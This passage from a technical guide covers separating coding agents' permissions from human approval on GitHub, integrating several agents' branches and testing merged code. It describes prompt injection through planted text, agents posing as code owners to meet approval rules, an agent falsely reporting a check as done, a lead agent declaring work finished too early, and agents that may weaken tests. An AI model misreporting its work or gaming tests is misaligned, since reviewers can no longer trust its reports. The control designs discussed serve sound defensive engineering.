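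- If the shop requires two approvals, the code owner rule guarantees only that one comes from an owner. The other could come from an agent whose approvals GitHub counts.

The last point also applies to GitHub's review agent, because administrators can now let Copilot code review give approvals that count towards the required number.

Requiring approval from code owners doesn't help if an agent can log in as one of them. GitHub would record the agent's approval as the person's, and that would meet the requirement. People's credentials therefore have to be kept where agents can't access them.

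Once the settings are in place, someone should use an agent's credentials to try each forbidden action on a harmless change. The forbidden actions are pushing to main, merging an approved pull request, approving another agent's work, dismissing a review and editing the protection rule. If GitHub allows any of them, the account's actual permissions don't match the table.

### Copilot cloud agent as an example

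GitHub has built much of this separation into its Copilot cloud agent. If one of the shop's developers assigns it the delivery bug, the agent gets a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/` and can push only there. If she instead mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent can push only to that pull request's branch. It can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly, so it can't choose a different destination. The repository's branch protections and required checks also apply to it.

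GitHub also lets only people with write access to the repository start the agent, and never passes it comments from anyone else. It removes hidden text, such as HTML comments in an issue, before passing the rest to the agent. These limits make it harder for an outsider to plant instructions, but someone with write access could still paste in harmful text without noticing.

The agent can't mark its draft pull request as ready, approve it or merge it, so the agent would share a row with the executing agents in the shop's table.

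The developer who asked for the fix can click "approve", but GitHub doesn't count her approval towards the required number. She chose the task, wrote the brief and can direct the work through comments, so GitHub treats her much like the author.

The rule also covers automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event. Whoever created an automation can't approve its pull requests. If the shop's lead engineer sets up every automation, she can't approve any of the resulting changes, so the other four have to review them.

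GitHub's rule covers the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. A team should test what happens when a developer asks Copilot to add code to a colleague's pull request and then approves that pull request. The colleague is the author and Copilot made the last push, so the author rule and the last-push rule may not stop the developer.

### What GitHub has loosened

When GitHub launched the agent in 2025, it could push only to a branch it had created, according to TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*. If a developer asked for changes to an existing pull request, Copilot opened a second pull request on top of it. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, Copilot now pushes directly to the existing branch, although a developer can still ask for a separate pull request. This is more convenient, but it is now more important to dismiss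 old approvals because the agent can add commits to a pull request that someone has already approved.

The rule on automated workflows has also become optional. GitHub (2025) announced in April that workflows would no longer start automatically on Copilot's changes and that a person would have to approve each run. GitHub already used the same mechanism for outside contributors. The wait slowed Copilot down, since it couldn't get test results until someone approved the run. In March, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip the approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

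If the shop switches the approval off, it should first remove secrets and write permissions from every workflow that runs on pull requests. Switching the approval off doesn't let the agent merge.

Since April 2026, Copilot has signed its commits, which lets GitHub verify that they came from the agent and that nobody has altered them. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains that the agent previously could not work in repositories that required signed commits on their protected branches. Teams that relied on this requirement to keep Copilot out now need another setting. A wrong fix to the delivery charge can still have a valid signature, because a signature does not show whether the code is correct.

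### An agent that cannot write to the repository

Copilot cloud agent can change one branch. In a stricter design, the agent can't change the repository and only submits a request, which a separate program checks and carries out. GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool for running coding agents inside GitHub Actions, works this way by default. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub made the tool generally available on 28 October 2026 for every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan.

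A developer describes the task in a text file and lists the permissions above it. For the delivery bug, the list might look like this:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
  add-comment:
```

The first part lets the agent read the code. The second lists its "safe outputs", the kinds of change it may request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes how separate jobs with the necessary permissions carry out the requests. In Actions, a job is a set of steps with its own permissions. The run goes as follows:

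1. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment, behind a firewall that limits which websites it can reach. It reads the repository, edits its own copy of the code and runs tests.
2. When the fix is finished, the agent asks for a pull request. The system saves the request and the diff as files instead of acting on them, and the agent's job ends.
3. A detection job examines the files for leaked passwords, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job also has no write permission and produces only a verdict. If it finds a threat, the run stops before anything reaches the repository.
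4. A program applies fixed rules. It checks that the developer allowed this kind of request, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text.
5. A new job, with permission to create a pull request, opens one containing the fix.

Under this arrangement, the agent never holds a credential that can change the repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would misuse even the channels it was allowed to use. Even if planted text takes over the agent completely, the agent can only submit requests of the listed kinds. The agent doesn't hold the key for its own language model either. A separate program adds the key when it forwards the agent's requests to the model.

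Isolation makes a coding agent harder to run because the agent needs compilers and other tools. GitHub describes a fundamental trade-off between withholding secrets from the agent and keeping it useful. GitHub lets the agent use many of the host machine's programs, but hides selected folders and makes most of the rest read-only.

The detection job is probably weaker than the separation of permissions. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, so it may miss the same problems. It also reads the agent's output and original instructions, which may contain the text that misled the agent. Teams can add conventional security scanners to this step, and those don't follow instructions hidden in the code.

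According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the safeguards don't cover workflows in which a developer grants write permission directly or adds custom jobs. In strict mode, the tool rejects direct write permissions when it prepares the workflow. A person should still approve changes to workflow files, and the code owner rule can require that.

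The main branch also needs its own protection, because the job that opens the pull request can write to the repository's contents. None of these steps establishes that the delivery charge is now correct, so the pull request still has to go through the merge gate like any other.

The built-in limits are probably enough for small fixes that Copilot can handle, if the team also protects its main branch. The read-only design is worth the extra set-up when an agent runs unattended or reads text from strangers, for example when it answers every new issue in a public repository.

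### Claude Code and GitLab's flows

Other agents have different defaults. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, can run on a developer's own computer. At Manji's startup it worked through the developers' GitHub accounts, so GitHub's rules for Copilot didn't apply to it. With an administrator's login, the agent could open a pull request, approve a colleague's, merge both and change the protection settings. A team that uses Claude Code this way has to create and restrict the separate account, starting from the table above.

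GitLab, a competing platform, launched goal-driven flows in October 2026. A developer states an objective, and agents carry the change through "review, tests, security scans, and approvals" without waiting between stages (GitLab, 2026). The company presents those waits as a problem to remove, whereas Copilot cloud agent stops at a draft until a person acts. GitLab (2026) also promises that custom flows run under one identity and policy and record how each change was made.

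Using one identity for the whole flow makes the record easier to follow, but it doesn't separate the writer from the approver. Before using such a flow on the shop's payment code, the team should find out whether the flow can give a required approval or only request one, and which account appears as the approver. If the flow can approve its own changes, the team needs an approval rule that only people can satisfy.

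## Let a parent process integrate the work of several agents

An executing agent with the permissions in the shop's table can finish a branch but can't merge it into main. A person can handle each branch as it arrives if only one agent is working, but when four or ten agents start from the same code and change it in different ways, someone has to combine their branches in an order that works. A parent process can do most of this on an integration branch, which then has to pass the merge gate like any other change.

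### Split the job into tasks

Suppose the shop wants these four changes:

| Task | May change | Relies on | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the double delivery charge | `delivery.py` | `orders.py` | Nothing |
| Let customers split an order between two addresses | `checkout.py` | `delivery.py`, `orders.py` | The delivery fix |
| Show the delivery charge in the confirmation email | `email.py` | `delivery.py` | The delivery fix |
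| Rewrite the help page on returns | `returns.md` | Nothing | Nothing |

According to *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, two tasks can run at the same time if neither writes a file that the other reads or writes. The split-order option reads `delivery.py`, which the delivery fix rewrites, so it has to wait, and so does the email. The help page shares no files with the other tasks, so the parent can start it right away, together with the delivery fix.

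This test compares only files, but according to the slides, tasks can also share an assumption. Once the delivery fix has merged, the split-order option and the email pass the test. But the agent writing the email will probably assume that an order has one address and one delivery charge. Someone has to decide what a split order costs and how the email should show it, and put the answer in both briefs before either agent starts. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) also recommends having agents write a plan for the parent to approve or reject before they start coding. In one demonstration, the parent rejected a plan for a new feature because it left out a change to the database.

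*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system in which a manager agent divides a job among several "engineer" agents and merges their work. When Geng and Neubig let agents split jobs freely, the agents missed important parts. The CAID manager therefore starts by mapping which parts of the code depend on which. It gives closely linked files to one engineer and hands out a task only when everything it depends on has been merged.

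The manager can still assign work badly. In two runs on a small machine-learning library, the finished code passed 34.3% and 8.7% of the tests, compared with 17.4% for a single agent. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned anyone to `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library depended on.

Before the agents start, the parent should also create and commit anything several of them will need, such as an empty function with an agreed name. Otherwise two agents may each write their own version.

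### Give each agent a worktree and a list of files

A worktree is a separate working copy of the repository, so that agents don't edit the same files on disk. One command creates a worktree and a branch for the delivery fix:

```
git worktree add -b agent/delivery ../delivery integration
```

The agent gets a `delivery` folder and an `agent/delivery` branch, which starts from the integration branch. It can leave the calculation half rewritten without breaking the tests that another agent is running.

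Geng and Neubig tested whether worktrees are necessary by putting all the engineers in one shared folder and telling them to keep to different files. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmarks Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries from a skeleton, and PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers in code.

| Set-up | Commit0-Lite score | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
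| Several agents in a shared folder | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Several agents with a worktree each | 59.1% | 63.3% |

Instructions alone helped on Commit0-Lite, where the file structure was clear from the start. On PaperBench, the manager had to work out a structure first, and several agents in one folder did slightly worse than a single agent.

A new worktree lacks any edits that the developer hasn't committed. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that copies those edits into the worktree and records them as a baseline commit. When it merges, it replays only what the agent did after that commit. It also stores its records in Git so that it can find the branches it was working on after a crash. If the folder isn't a usable Git repository, the assistant works directly in the developer's files. A parent process that controls merges should instead stop and report the problem.

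Worktrees separate agents' files but little else. They share one repository, so an agent can still move or delete another agent's branch, and every agent can access a test database or saved login on the machine. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes stronger isolation, in which each agent has its own container and copy of the repository.

An agent can write anywhere in its worktree, even to files that its brief doesn't list, so the parent has to compare the list with the actual changes afterwards. Some shared files are best closed to every executing agent. For example, CAID's engineer agents may not commit changes to the files that initialise a Python package.

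### Collect the hand-over and check it

The agent stops when it has committed its work or opened a draft pull request. Its hand-over to the parent should contain:

- the base revision (the commit it started from) and the head revision
- the diff, with a list of changed files
- the tests it ran and their results
- open risks, such as a case it was unsure about or a departure from the brief.

Agents often leave out the risks unless the brief asks for them. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, each worker agent at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports its concerns, deviations and findings along with what it did. For the delivery fix, a note such as "I assumed that gift cards count as deliveries" might reveal a mistake that no test covers.

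The parent should treat all of this as claims. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, describe an agent that promised its partner to add a check at particular lines and later reported, with a tick mark, that it had finished. After the merge, the check wasn't there. The partner had relied on the message because it couldn't see the other branch. A parent process can see every branch, so it can do the following:

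1. Confirm that the branch's latest commit is the head revision in the hand-over and that the branch really starts from the base revision.
2. Produce the diff itself and compare the changed files with the agent's list. If the delivery fix also edits `checkout.py`, it goes back, even if the edit looks useful.
3. Run the tests on the head revision, using the integration branch's copies of the existing tests in case the agent has weakened them.
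4. Send a person any open risk that needs a decision, such as the question about gift cards.

A script can do everything here except judge which risks need a decision, and it can simply forward all of them.

Sometimes an agent runs out of time before it makes a commit that can be checked. Geng and Neubig tell their manager to look through the engineer's worktree, work out which parts are complete and merge those. This saves work, but it also merges code that the engineer never declared finished. For the shop's payment code, it would be safer to give the half-finished branch to another agent with the original brief.

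### Merge in order and send failures back

The parent merges the delivery fix first because two other tasks depend on it, then runs the tests on the integration branch. The dependent tasks start only when the combined code has passed, a point UT Austin calls a barrier. The agents for split orders and the email therefore get worktrees that already contain the new calculation and don't have to guess what it will look like.

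If Git reports a conflict in CAID, the engineer agent whose branch caused it brings the latest main branch into its own worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits a new commit. This way the parent, which CAID calls the manager, doesn't have to write code. The engineer's context includes the reasons for its own changes but may not include the reasons for the other agent's, so the parent should also send it the other agent's brief.

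Work that fails a test also goes back to its author, with the test's output and the exact revision that failed. The number of attempts should be limited, and Osmani suggests allowing an agent at most eight and giving the task to a fresh agent if the first one gets stuck on the same error three times. Each new attempt goes through all the checks.

When the batch is complete, the parent opens a pull request from the integration branch to main, where the organization's required checks and approvals apply.

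### Ten agents and ten tickets

In *Ten worktrees, ten agents, one merge train* (2026), the developer of Bernstein, an open-source tool that runs several coding agents at once, describes building ten features for the tool in an afternoon in April. Each of his ten tickets listed the conditions for success, the folder the agent could add code to, the tests it should write and what it must leave alone. A Python script without a language model started ten agents running Claude Opus 4.7, each in its own worktree and on its own branch. Each agent opened a pull request to an integration branch, and the developer read the pull requests and merged them one by one.

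Much of this worked. Nine agents kept to the folders in their tickets, and none touched another ticket's module. The agents added about 360 tests. But three things went wrong:

- Six of the ten pull requests failed an automated check on the first push (elsewhere the same account mentions three agents with such faults). The tickets asked for code that was "ruff-clean", after a Python tool called Ruff that both finds errors and checks formatting. The agents had run only the error check. The repairs took less than five minutes altogether.
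- Three agents wrote files into the main working folder instead of their own worktrees. Each command ran in a fresh shell, so an agent that had switched to its worktree in one command was back in the main folder for the next. Both the tickets and the project's instruction file warned about this. The agents redid the work in the right place before pushing, and no stray commits resulted.
- Three branches conflicted with earlier merges, all in one file that lists the program's commands. Each agent had added its own command at the same spot. The developer kept both additions every time, which took under two minutes per conflict.

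A parent process could have prevented the formatting failures by running the repository's checks before it accepted a branch. Osmani suggests a hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to finish and keeps the agent working until the checks pass. The stray files are also easy to detect, because the main folder should have no changes before a merge.

Resolving these conflicts automatically is hard. "Keep both" was right for a list of commands, but a script that applied the same rule to the shop's delivery calculation could bring back the double charge. The developer planned to change the program so that each feature registers its commands in a separate file and agents no longer need to edit the same list.

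All ten pull requests were open after about 25 minutes, and all ten were in the integration branch after about 70, so merging, including the repeat test runs, took longer than writing the code. To read the whole diff of roughly 12,000 lines in those 70 minutes, the developer would have had to read more than 170 lines a minute, which is too fast to follow the logic of unfamiliar code. He must have relied largely on tests that the agents wrote themselves when he decided to merge. The account also isn't evidence of how well a script integrates code, because the script only started the agents and a person did the rest.

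### A script or an agent as the parent

UT Austin's slides outline a parent script of about a dozen lines. It starts every task that is ready, waits for the results, requires that each agent's tests passed, merges the branches and runs the full test suite. Then it determines which tasks are ready next. Anyone can read the script to see in advance what it will merge. However, if two agents edited the same lines, the script has to stop or send the work back, because it has no way to determine what the shop wants. If two changes merge cleanly but contradict each other, the script catches the problem only if a test fails.

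An agent can read both briefs and both diffs and work out how the changes fit together. In an example from *Orchestrator*, a short description of this pattern, the parent agent merges a branch of new tests, resolves a conflict in a test file, runs the tests, sees them pass and goes on to the next branch. *Orchestrator* also notes that the parent agent needs more privileges than the others.

In the example, the parent has also just edited a test file, which is a problem. If it dropped an awkward test while resolving the conflict, passing the tests is weaker evidence that the code works. A resolved conflict is new code, so the parent is merging code it wrote itself, which is what the shop was trying to avoid.

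*AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lets a manager agent make repairs under tighter rules. The manager works in its own worktree and can't change the tests or the task definitions. The surrounding program records each repair, checks which files it changes and which revision it started from, and merges it only if it passes.

The shop could get a similar result by dividing the parent's job between a script and an agent. The script holds the account that can merge. When it meets a conflict, it starts an agent with only an executing agent's permissions, which returns its resolution as a branch. The script checks that branch like any other, and a reviewer can later find the resolution as a separate commit. UT Austin similarly advises using code for steps known in advance and a model only where splitting or combining the work needs judgement.

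Dividing the job also keeps the agent's part small. At one stage, Cursor had a single lead agent that planned the work, started the workers, reviewed and edited code, merged the results and decided when the project was finished. It began to pause at random and no longer started workers. Lin adds that it merged changes improperly and declared the work finished too early. He blames the number of roles it had at once.

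### Two projects that worked without an integrator

Cursor later removed the integrator. In early 2026, it had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Planner agents created tasks, and worker agents completed them and pushed the results to a shared branch. Cursor had originally included an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Lin's second account describes hundreds of workers waiting on a single integrator. Cursor tried changing the prompts before it removed the role.

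The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and Cursor accepted some errors in exchange for that speed. Earlier, when Cursor required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. So Cursor let small errors through and relied on other agents to repair them soon afterwards. Lin describes the error rate as small and constant but doesn't give a figure. He thinks such a system still needs a final "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and cleans it up before release.

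Cursor didn't intend the browser for outside use. In another experiment, agents migrated Cursor's own product to a different interface framework, and the result passed early checks after three weeks but still needed careful review. Lin gives no measurements from the version with an integrator, so it's hard to know whether any integrator would have failed or only this one.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) dates his account to 5 February. There was no parent agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the repository, did the work, merged the other agents' changes into its copy and pushed the result. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.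 It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. According to Willison, an outside expert, Chris Lattner, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could usually sort them out. Two other problems were more serious:

- When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only some files with the new one, so that each agent had different files to debug.
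- Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added automated tests with stricter enforcement, so that new commits couldn't break existing code. Even so, he lists frequent breakages among the project's remaining limits.

An integrator would not have helped with the kernel bug, because the mistake was giving every agent the same task. It might have helped with the breakages. Carlini let the agents keep merging their own work, but he still had to add a check that changes had to pass before entering the shared code, and by then much of the compiler already existed.

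### Experiments with and without a manager

In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues gave two agents separate features to add to the same project. The agents could message each other but couldn't see each other's files. When both had finished, a script combined their changes, and a small model cleaned up trivial conflicts such as indentation. Across 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

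Messages reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the file between them and still failed because they had never discussed which values to use.

Geng and Neubig found that several agents could do better than one if a manager merged their work. For PaperBench they used two engineers, and for Commit0-Lite four. Scores rose with all three models they tried:

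| Model | PaperBench, alone | PaperBench, with manager | Commit0-Lite, alone | Commit0-Lite, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 42.3% | 57.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 46.5% |

GLM's gain on Commit0-Lite could be chance (p = 0.095). With Claude on Commit0-Lite, using a team of agents instead of one raised the average cost per library from $1.90 to $8.10 and the running time from about 12 minutes to 26. The team took longer despite working in parallel, partly because the manager merges one branch at a time. Giving a single agent twice as many steps barely improved its score, so the team's gain probably doesn't come from extra effort alone. Four engineers did better than two on Commit0-Lite, but eight did worse than four.

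CAID's manager normally relies on the engineers' own tests to check quality. On eight of the libraries, Geng and Neubig also tried having the manager review the work before each merge. The pass rate was 60.2% with these reviews and 55.1% without, and the running time rose by about 64%. This comparison is only suggestive because it comes from the development stage, but it comes closest to measuring what the integrator's review adds.

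Zhang and colleagues compared five arrangements, using ten freely downloadable models on 19 tasks. They counted how many tests the finished code passed and checked 52 dependencies, places where one agent's code relies on another's.

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Dependencies satisfied | Final task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 51.0% | 27.4% | 21.6% |
| Specialists work one after another | 47.9% | 22.7% | 13.2% |
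| Specialists work in parallel, script merges | 41.9% | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| As above, plus a manager that can't edit code | 48.0% | 18.8% | 13.2% |
| As above, but the manager can make repairs | 57.4% | 31.3% | 21.1% |

Parallel work with a plain scripted merge did worst. A manager that could only inspect, give feedback and request further attempts recovered most of the lost test results but only about a third of the lost dependencies. The manager that could make repairs did best on both measures, which supports using an agent as the parent. But that manager could also see the list of dependencies and the results of the benchmark's own checks, and few parent processes will have either in practice.

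The tests often missed failures in how the agents' parts worked together. Even with the repairing manager, the code in 14.2% of cases passed at least 80% of the tests but satisfied none of the dependencies.

Adding agents also lowered the scores of some of the better models. Working alone, two of them passed 93.6% of the tests, but only 86.7% and 89.9% in their best multi-agent arrangements. One agent making the shop's four small changes in turn may do just as well and cost less. A parent process or human reviewer would still do the merge.

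### Why the results disagree

None of these studies compares a central integrator with agents that merge their own work while keeping everything else the same. CAID uses a single agent as its comparison. CooperBench had no integrator, and its agents never saw the combined code. Carlini's agents, by contrast, pulled in each other's changes and could test the result before pushing. CooperBench therefore shows what happens when nobody integrates the work, but it provides little evidence about agents that integrate it themselves.

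Scale probably explains much of Cursor's trouble. At 1,000 commits an hour, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds per commit, too little to run most test suites. The number of agents one integrator can handle is roughly the time an agent needs per task divided by the time the integrator needs per branch. If the shop's agents take 40 minutes per task and the parent takes 4 minutes to check, merge and test a branch, one parent can keep up with ten agents. CAID ran at most eight engineers, and its manager usually didn't review code in detail.

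Cursor could also tolerate a shared branch that was often slightly broken because no customers depended on it. The shop can't tolerate that on main if it deploys after every merge. Carlini had large test suites and an existing compiler to compare results with, so agents could tell whether a merge had gone wrong. There is no similar way to check what a split order should cost.

Some of the difference may come from the models, since Carlini used a newer one than CooperBench did. The earlier Claude models he tried on the same project couldn't produce a compiler that handled large, real programs. Agents may therefore be better at merging now than they were in CooperBench's tests.

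For a team with up to about ten agents and code that customers use, a central parent is the safer choice, and its delays are tolerable. If branches start to queue, the team can give each area of the code its own parent and integration branch. It can also keep the gate only at main, as Manji suggests, and let agents merge freely into a shared integration branch, which is roughly how Lin's "green" branch would work. Changes would then reach the gate in large batches. An hour's work at Cursor's peak would contain about 1,000 commits, far too many for a person to review, so the tests would have to be good enough for the team to rely on them almost entirely.

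## Test the combined result before or after the merge

Passing tests show that an agent's branch works with the version of the main branch it started from. Other changes have usually merged by the time the branch is ready, so nobody has yet run the combined code that customers would get. A team can test that combination before each merge, which keeps the main branch working but makes changes wait in a queue. The team can instead merge first and test the combined code before deploying it, as Anthropic does now that its agents produce more changes than a single queue could handle.

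### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose agent A makes the shop's delivery charge depend on the customer's country, while agent B writes a new invoice. After both branches merge, the code contains these four lines:

```
def delivery_charge(order, country):             # delivery.py, from agent A
    return RATES[country]                        # delivery.py, from agent A
def invoice_total(order):                        # invoice.py, from agent B
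    return order.goods + delivery_charge(order)  # invoice.py, from agent B
```

When the agents started, `delivery_charge` needed only an order. Agent A added a required country argument and updated every call that existed at the time, so its tests pass. Agent B's call fits the old version, so B's tests pass too. Git reports no conflict, as with the delivery fix and the split-order option. After the merge, the last line fails whenever a customer asks for an invoice, because it doesn't supply a country.

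*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) sorts such failures by when they appear. A textual conflict stops the merge, for example when two branches change the same lines or one edits a file that the other deleted. A build conflict doesn't stop the merge, but the merged code fails to compile or fails a tool's checks. With a semantic conflict, the code merges, compiles and passes those checks, but the program does the wrong thing when it runs. Git can't detect the last two kinds because they are conflicts of meaning and it compares only text.

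In a language such as Java, the invoice code would cause a build conflict, because the compiler checks that every call matches its function. Python reports the error only when the call runs. If agent A had instead changed the charge from dollars to cents, nothing would crash, and the invoice would add $495 for a delivery that costs $4.95. Only a test that calculates an invoice using the real delivery code would catch that.

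### How often changes conflict

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. About four in five were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository. The researchers took one such pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two branches with Git. They could test 716 pairs. Merge conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs written by the same kind of agent and 41.7% of those written by different kinds.

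The conflicts were mostly in source code rather than in dependency lists. In about 42% of cases, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created the same file with different contents. Some of the conflicting pairs of changes may have been rival attempts at the same task that nobody meant to combine. If so, the rates overstate how often a parent process would encounter conflicts after dividing the work properly.

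*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared each pull request with its target branch instead. Of 107,026 agent-written pull requests, 27.67% had a textual conflict. Conflicts were more common in larger pull requests, rising from about 10% of those that changed around 2 lines to nearly 30% of those that changed around 25. The dataset covers only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, so the rate for all agent-written pull requests is probably lower.

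Neither study measured conflicts of meaning, which can't be found without the project's own tests. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes such conflicts between human developers' changes at Uber, the ride-hailing company. Developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes before the launch of a new version of the passenger app. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours looking for the responsible changes, and had to block further merges because new ones were making the problem worse.

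The risk grows quickly with the number of changes because each can conflict with every other. Among n changes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If q is the chance that a given pair conflicts, the chance of at least one conflict is

1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2)

With 16 changes, there are 120 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%.

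| Changes open at once | Pairs | Chance of at least one conflict, if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 8 | 28 | 25% |
| 16 | 120 | 70% |
| 32 | 496 | 99% |

The formula assumes that pairs conflict independently, but real conflicts tend to cluster. In the Bernstein project, for example, three branches all conflicted in the file that listed the program's commands. When conflicts cluster, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same q, but the conflicts that do occur come several at a time.

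Uber's measurements are consistent with this, although they cover something narrower. For changes that touched related parts of Uber's Android and iOS apps, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues measured how often the last of several changes broke the main branch only in combination with the earlier ones. This happened 5% of the time with two changes and 40% with sixteen. If each of the 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of causing such a break, the rate would be 54%.

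### How a merge queue works

A merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it, would handle the two agents' changes like this:

1. The country change has met the other conditions of the merge gate, such as approval, and joins the line. The invoice joins behind it.
2. The queue creates a temporary branch from the current main branch plus the country change, and runs the required checks on it.
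3. It creates a second temporary branch from main plus both changes, and runs the same checks there.
4. The first set of checks passes, so the queue merges the country change. The second fails, so the queue ejects the invoice and reports the failure to its author. Any change further back gets a new test without the invoice.

Agent B can now correct its call and rejoin the queue. The queue catches the crash only if a test requests an invoice. The queue also has to be the only way to change main, because if someone pushes a commit straight to main while the checks are running, those checks no longer test the code that the merge will produce.

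The simplest queue tests one change at a time, which becomes too slow as the number of changes grows. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 changes a day and 30-minute checks, the last change in line would wait over 20 days. The Rust programming language project used this kind of queue at the time of their paper.

Batching tests several changes together and merges them all if they pass. If they fail, the queue divides the batch and tests the parts. If 2% of changes fail, a batch of 10 fails 18% of the time and a batch of 50 fails 64% of the time, so a queue with large batches spends much of its time dividing them. A team that later undoes part of a batch may also end up with a version that nobody tested, since the queue tested only the final result.

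Other queues start testing every change at once, on the assumption that the changes ahead of it will pass. This saves a lot of time when they do, but one failure near the front makes the queue restart all the test runs behind it.

Uber's SubmitQueue tests changes in different combinations. For two changes, it can test main plus the first, main plus both, and main plus only the second, in case the first fails. Testing every combination for n changes takes 2^n − 1 runs, which is 7 for three changes but 1,023 for ten. SubmitQueue therefore uses a statistical model to estimate which changes will pass and runs only the tests it is most likely to need. It also identifies changes that can't affect each other, so they don't have to wait for each other. With these methods, it could handle thousands of changes a day.

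Even so, *CI at Scale* (2025) found that SubmitQueue abandoned many test runs before they finished and that small changes got stuck behind large ones that conflicted with them. Most teams won't need a system this elaborate. GitHub (2024) used the merge queue it sells to customers to merge hundreds of its own pull requests a day.

### When the line gets too long

If the checks take ten minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can merge 6 changes an hour, or 144 a day. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company that roughly doubled its merges with AI, to about 70 on its busiest weekdays. The queue could test 70 changes in 11 hours and 40 minutes, but a developer who finished in the late afternoon might wait until night for the merge.

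At 30,000 merges a day, a new change arrives every 2.9 seconds. Each check takes 600 seconds, so about 208 must run at once. A large company can pay for that many machines, but in a queue that assumes success, the last of the 208 runs is useful only if all 207 changes ahead of it pass. If 1% of changes fail, the chance of that is 0.99^207, or about 12%, so the queue would restart about seven out of eight runs in that position. Batching has the same problem, because a queue that tested one batch at a time would need batches of 208 to keep up.

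A team can raise the limit and still test before the merge. It can make the checks faster, have agents run them before submitting so that fewer changes fail in the queue, or let unrelated changes pass each other, as Uber did. SmolForge's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* proposes extending the last idea to release, with separate lanes for areas such as authentication and the database. Only changes that need the same part of the live service would then wait for each other. SmolForge suggests this because its agents wrote code faster, but a single deployment queue kept the finished work from reaching users any sooner.

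### How Anthropic moved its tests

Anthropic keeps its code in a monorepo, a single repository for the whole company. Its people and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day into it in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. These figures come from Anthropic's 13 October post, "Redesigning source control at Anthropic", as reported in @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Anthropic's summary of the post calls source control the company's biggest development bottleneck at that point.

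One difficulty was Git itself, which is designed to give every user a complete copy of the repository. The history of Anthropic's main branch alone took up almost 100 GB, and automated tests fetched the code about 25 million times a day, or roughly 800 times per merge. If every test had fetched everything, they would have moved over 600 petabytes a day, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Anthropic spread the load across several hundred internal copies of the repository, but these became harder to operate as merges increased.

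A team of seven therefore built Scion, a version control system for this one repository, and moved the company over in five months. Scion keeps the history on central servers, and each machine fetches only the files it reads. It stores each change as a "changeset", which lists the changed files and where to find their new contents. The servers can accept many changesets at once without locking the repository or coordinating with each other. Test machines now get their code in seconds instead of minutes.

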